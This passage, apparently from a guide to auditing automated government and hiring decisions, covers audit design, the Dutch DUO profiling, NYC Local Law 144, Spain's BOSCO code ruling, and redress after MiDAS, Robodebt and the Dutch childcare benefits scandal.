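| Case files chosen at random | How often decisions are wrong | Errors that the files themselves conceal |
| Staff interviews | How reviewers say they use the output | How often they really follow it |

Black-box testing is weakest against rare faults. If a fault affects 1 in 2,000 claims, an auditor who submits 1,000 random test claims has about a 39% chance of triggering it. Someone reading the invented agency's code might notice within an hour that the program ignores flat numbers. Agencies can let auditors work on agency premises or in a locked computing environment to address the common worry that outsiders will leak code or personal data.

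An auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays them. A vendor's usual auditor may lose the next contract after a critical report, and an agency's internal auditor may work for the manager who bought the system. An auditor appointed by parliament or a court has less to fear from the vendor or the agency.

Auditors should also write down their test before seeing the results. Suppose an auditor compares 20 pairs of groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, even if the system treats every group alike. An auditor who wants a clean result can also report only the comparisons that look good. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) recommends drawing up criteria from the law in advance, which also allows a second auditor to repeat the work.

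Publishing the audit report lets outsiders check the method, and a duty to respond stops the agency from ignoring the report. For each finding, the agency should have to say by a fixed date what it will change or why it disagrees.

### The Dutch student-finance checks

Between 2012 and 2023 the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents really lived away from home. It gave more than 350,000 students a score from 0 to 180 based on their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk, and staff used the risk categories to decide whom to investigate.

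The score did not use ethnicity, and DUO held no data on it. After people raised concerns about bias, DUO asked the national statistics office for totals by country of birth and origin. The non-profit Algorithm Audit compared these totals with DUO's records and found that students with a non-European migration background were at a disadvantage.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, then tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on background. Their program repeatedly splits students into groups to find ones that the algorithm treats differently. They tested the differences on a fifth of the data that they had held back, so that the program could not pick out a chance pattern and confirm it on the same students. For 2014 it found three groups.

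| Typical students in the group | Share of students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, often living far from their parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational students living near their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |

If students within each group had the same chance of a high-risk rating whatever their background, DUO would have rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of the others. The real gap may differ, because the auditors had only totals, not each student's background.

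These figures show unequal selection, but not how often students in each group broke the rules. Outcomes were available for only 3,179 students whom DUO had reviewed by hand. To compare the groups fairly, DUO would have to visit students picked at random. If misuse were equally common in every group, the score would have burdened some students for no reason. If it were much more common among vocational students living near home, DUO would have a better defence, since EU law allows a rule with unequal effects if it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. An agency that never measures misuse in each group will struggle to prove that its rule meets this test.

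In 2024 the education minister apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan. The unequal selection had gone unnoticed for over ten years, although DUO could have asked for the same national totals much earlier.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has required covered employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated tools they use for hiring or promotion, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates a group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool puts forward 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

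The ratio shows unequal selection but doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also don't specify how much access the auditor gets or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. A tool might have a ratio of 0.95 while the managers who use it reject most of the women it recommends.

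*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) identifies a larger gap in this law, which does not require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if they rely on the tool alone, give it more weight than anything else or use it to overrule other conclusions. In the first six months, employers published only 19 audits. Perhaps few used such tools, or perhaps many decided they were exempt or ignored the law.

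In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" over the law's first two years. State auditors phoned the city's helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department had found one problem when it looked at the published audits of 32 companies, but the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations when they looked at the same 32.

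Even the auditors' count is weak evidence about employers in general, because the 32 companies came from lists of firms that had published an audit. Firms that used a tool but published no audit were excluded. This is the same selective labels problem that arose with claimants.

The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a way of looking for violations itself, or to investigate fully all those the auditors had listed. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a department that waits for complaints, and doesn't receive most of them, would have little evidence either way. It could write to 200 employers chosen at random and ask what tools they use, which would take some postage and a few weeks of follow-up calls.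 If 40 had an unaudited tool that the law covered, the department could estimate that 20% of employers did, give or take 5.5 percentage points.

An employer in breach can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege. Such a review may lead employers to fix faults, but it can also keep those faults hidden from the candidates the tool rejected.

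### The BOSCO source code

BOSCO is a Spanish government program that determines who gets a discount on electricity bills. An energy company enters an applicant's details, and the program returns a yes or no, usually without reasons. In 2018 Civio, a foundation that investigates public bodies, asked for its technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. Two courts agreed that the ministry could keep the code secret.

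The lower of those courts reasoned that the documents already explained how the program worked, and that anyone refused the discount could challenge the decision. In September 2025 the Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo, 2025) overturned the refusals to release the code and ordered the state to hand it over. A functional description explains what a program is supposed to do, but people need the code to check whether its instructions follow the legal rules. The judges added that applicants who receive no reasons find it harder to complain effectively, and that an error in an automated program is repeated across many decisions.

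The state had argued that releasing the code would infringe its copyright and help attackers. The court accepted that the copyright existed and that disclosure could create risks, but it required the state to weigh both against the public interest in each case. The ministry had described the security risk only in general terms.

Civio's *Management Report 2025* presents the ruling as establishing a right to know about and understand any public algorithm that affects people's rights. The judgment is narrower on source code, stating that transparency may sometimes require access to it. BOSCO applies entitlement rules that are already public, but a fraud unit could still argue for keeping its selection code secret.

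Winning in court also did not get Civio the code quickly. Its *Towards transparency of automated decisions* explains that in 2019 the foundation revealed errors in BOSCO that stopped eligible people from getting help. At the end of 2025, Civio was still waiting for the code and had made enforcing the judgment a goal for 2026. A court order for access therefore needs a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

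### From one appeal to every affected case

When an audit or an appeal exposes a fault, the easiest response is to stop using the system. Computer Weekly observes that victims usually get little or no justice beyond that. Switching off the invented agency's matching program would protect future claimants, but the people it had already refused would still not have their money.

Joan Price's appeal gives the agency enough information to find other people who may have been refused because of the same problem. Her match failed because the bank record had no flat number, so staff can search the log for every refusal that relied on the same kind of match. They can do this only if the agency kept the inputs and the program version for each decision. If it kept only the final letters, someone would have to read them all.

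While it investigates, the agency should stop using these matches for new decisions and stop collecting money it demanded because of them. Otherwise new cases will keep arriving while staff review the old ones, and people will keep paying debts they may not owe.

The agency then has to decide whether to review each refusal or reverse them all. Suppose 270 of the 300 were wrong, the average refund is £2,000, and a review takes 45 minutes of an officer's time at £30 an hour. Reversing everything would give £60,000 to 30 people who were not entitled to it, while reviewing every case would cost £6,750. Reviewing is cheaper, but the 270 people wrongly refused would have to wait. If 299 of the refusals were wrong, reversing everything would be both cheaper and faster. The agency can shorten the wait by checking its own records first and paying at once wherever a council tax bill shows a separate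 household. If the method itself was unlawful, none of the refusals is valid and the agency should reverse them all.

People wronged by past decisions should not have to apply for what they are owed. In the earlier example, only 40 of the 230 people the agency wronged appealed, and many of the rest would probably not file a claim either, for the same reasons. The agency knows whom it refused, so it can recalculate each award and pay the money with interest. It should also refund penalties and consider losses such as court fees for rent arrears.

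Repayment does not correct the mistake in other organizations' records. If the agency told a landlord, a debt collector or a credit bureau that Price owed money, it has to tell them that she did not, and check that they have changed their records. The agency should also send each person a letter that explains what went wrong and how it worked out the payment, with a new right to appeal if the sum looks wrong. It should tell people whose refusals the review upheld about the review too, since some of them will have evidence that the agency lacks.

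Reviewing 300 old cases would take 225 hours, or about six weeks for one officer. Managers may object that this takes officers away from people waiting for a first decision, but the amount of work is manageable. In the following three scandals, the agencies let errors accumulate until the repair involved tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment system compared claimants' information with employers' records and treated many discrepancies as fraud. It sent people a questionnaire and could automatically find that they had committed fraud if they did not answer within ten days. The state then demanded repayment of the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

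An agency review completed in 2017 found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS had made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. That makes about 44,000 false accusations of fraud. The cases staff handled may have been different in kind, so the two rates do not measure how much human review helped, but a 44% error rate shows that human review was nowhere near enough.

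Appeals did little because many people did not know they had anything to appeal. The agency often sent notices to old addresses or to online accounts that claimants had stopped using after they found work. By the time the state seized a tax refund, the 30-day deadline to appeal had usually passed. Lawyers and journalists noticed the pattern when many people came forward with similar stories, and a group of claimants sued in federal court in April 2015. That summer, Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone.

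The settlement of that lawsuit in early 2017 led the state to review the old cases and refund about $21 million. Compensation took much longer. Claimants had to go to the Michigan Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The $20 million settlement that followed became final in 2024, more than ten years after the first false findings. Divided equally among 44,000 people, it would be about $450 each, though not all of them qualified for a share.

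### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that looked for overpaid welfare benefits from 2015 to 2019. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights if the person did not supply payslips. But entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging would show her earning A$500 every fortnight, including those in which she had correctly reported no income.

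The averaging method had no basis in law, and the social services department's own lawyers had warned of this before the scheme began. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare disputes, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal against them. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt, while officials kept using the same method to send demands to others.

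The government also recalculated the debt of a woman who had challenged the scheme in the Federal Court, reducing it to zero before a judge could rule. In a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful, and the court made a formal declaration. By then the government had also stopped relying on averaging alone.

Refunds came fairly quickly after that. In May 2020 the government announced it would repay A$721 million on 470,000 debts. It could repay people without asking them to prove anything, because the method itself was at fault. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs.

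A royal commission reported in 2023 on what officials and ministers had known. The claimants' lawyers used the new evidence to reopen the question of compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval. Shared equally among 433,000 people, that would be about A$1,100 each. Refunds began within months of the court's declaration, but the government took almost six years to agree to the larger sum for the harm.

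### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

*How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The authority's risk model used nationality as an indicator, and O'Sullivan says the system penalised people with low incomes and dual nationality. When staff found a fault in a claim, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution to childcare costs, they often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A parent who had underpaid the nursery by a few hundred euros could owe more than €10,000.

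Many of the parents who appealed lost because the courts agreed with the tax authority. The country's highest court for such disputes, a division of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Parents also had trouble contesting the accusations because the tax authority held back parts of their files.

The pressure came from outside the appeals process. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families in one fraud investigation. The families' lawyer, two news organisations and several members of parliament kept asking for documents. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month.

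O'Sullivan argues that a system with a punitive aim can pass an audit that only compares error rates between groups. In this case, an auditor could have removed nationality from the model and equalised the error rates, and families would still have lost a year's benefit over a missing signature. An audit has to examine both who gets flagged and what happens to them afterwards. Auditors still need to compare groups, because this can reveal that some families face the harsh rule more often than others.

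The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, but parents had to register by the end of 2023. Almost 70,000 did. By 2025 officials had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, which implies at least €1.2 billion in basic payments. Officials had to examine tens of thousands of old files, and many parents waited years for a full assessment.

A flat payment spares people from documenting every loss, but €30,000 is generous for a parent who had to repay €2,000 and far too little for one who lost a home. Parents can claim more if they show their losses were higher. At the start of 2026, many of those claims were still open, more than six years after the Council of State reversed its position.
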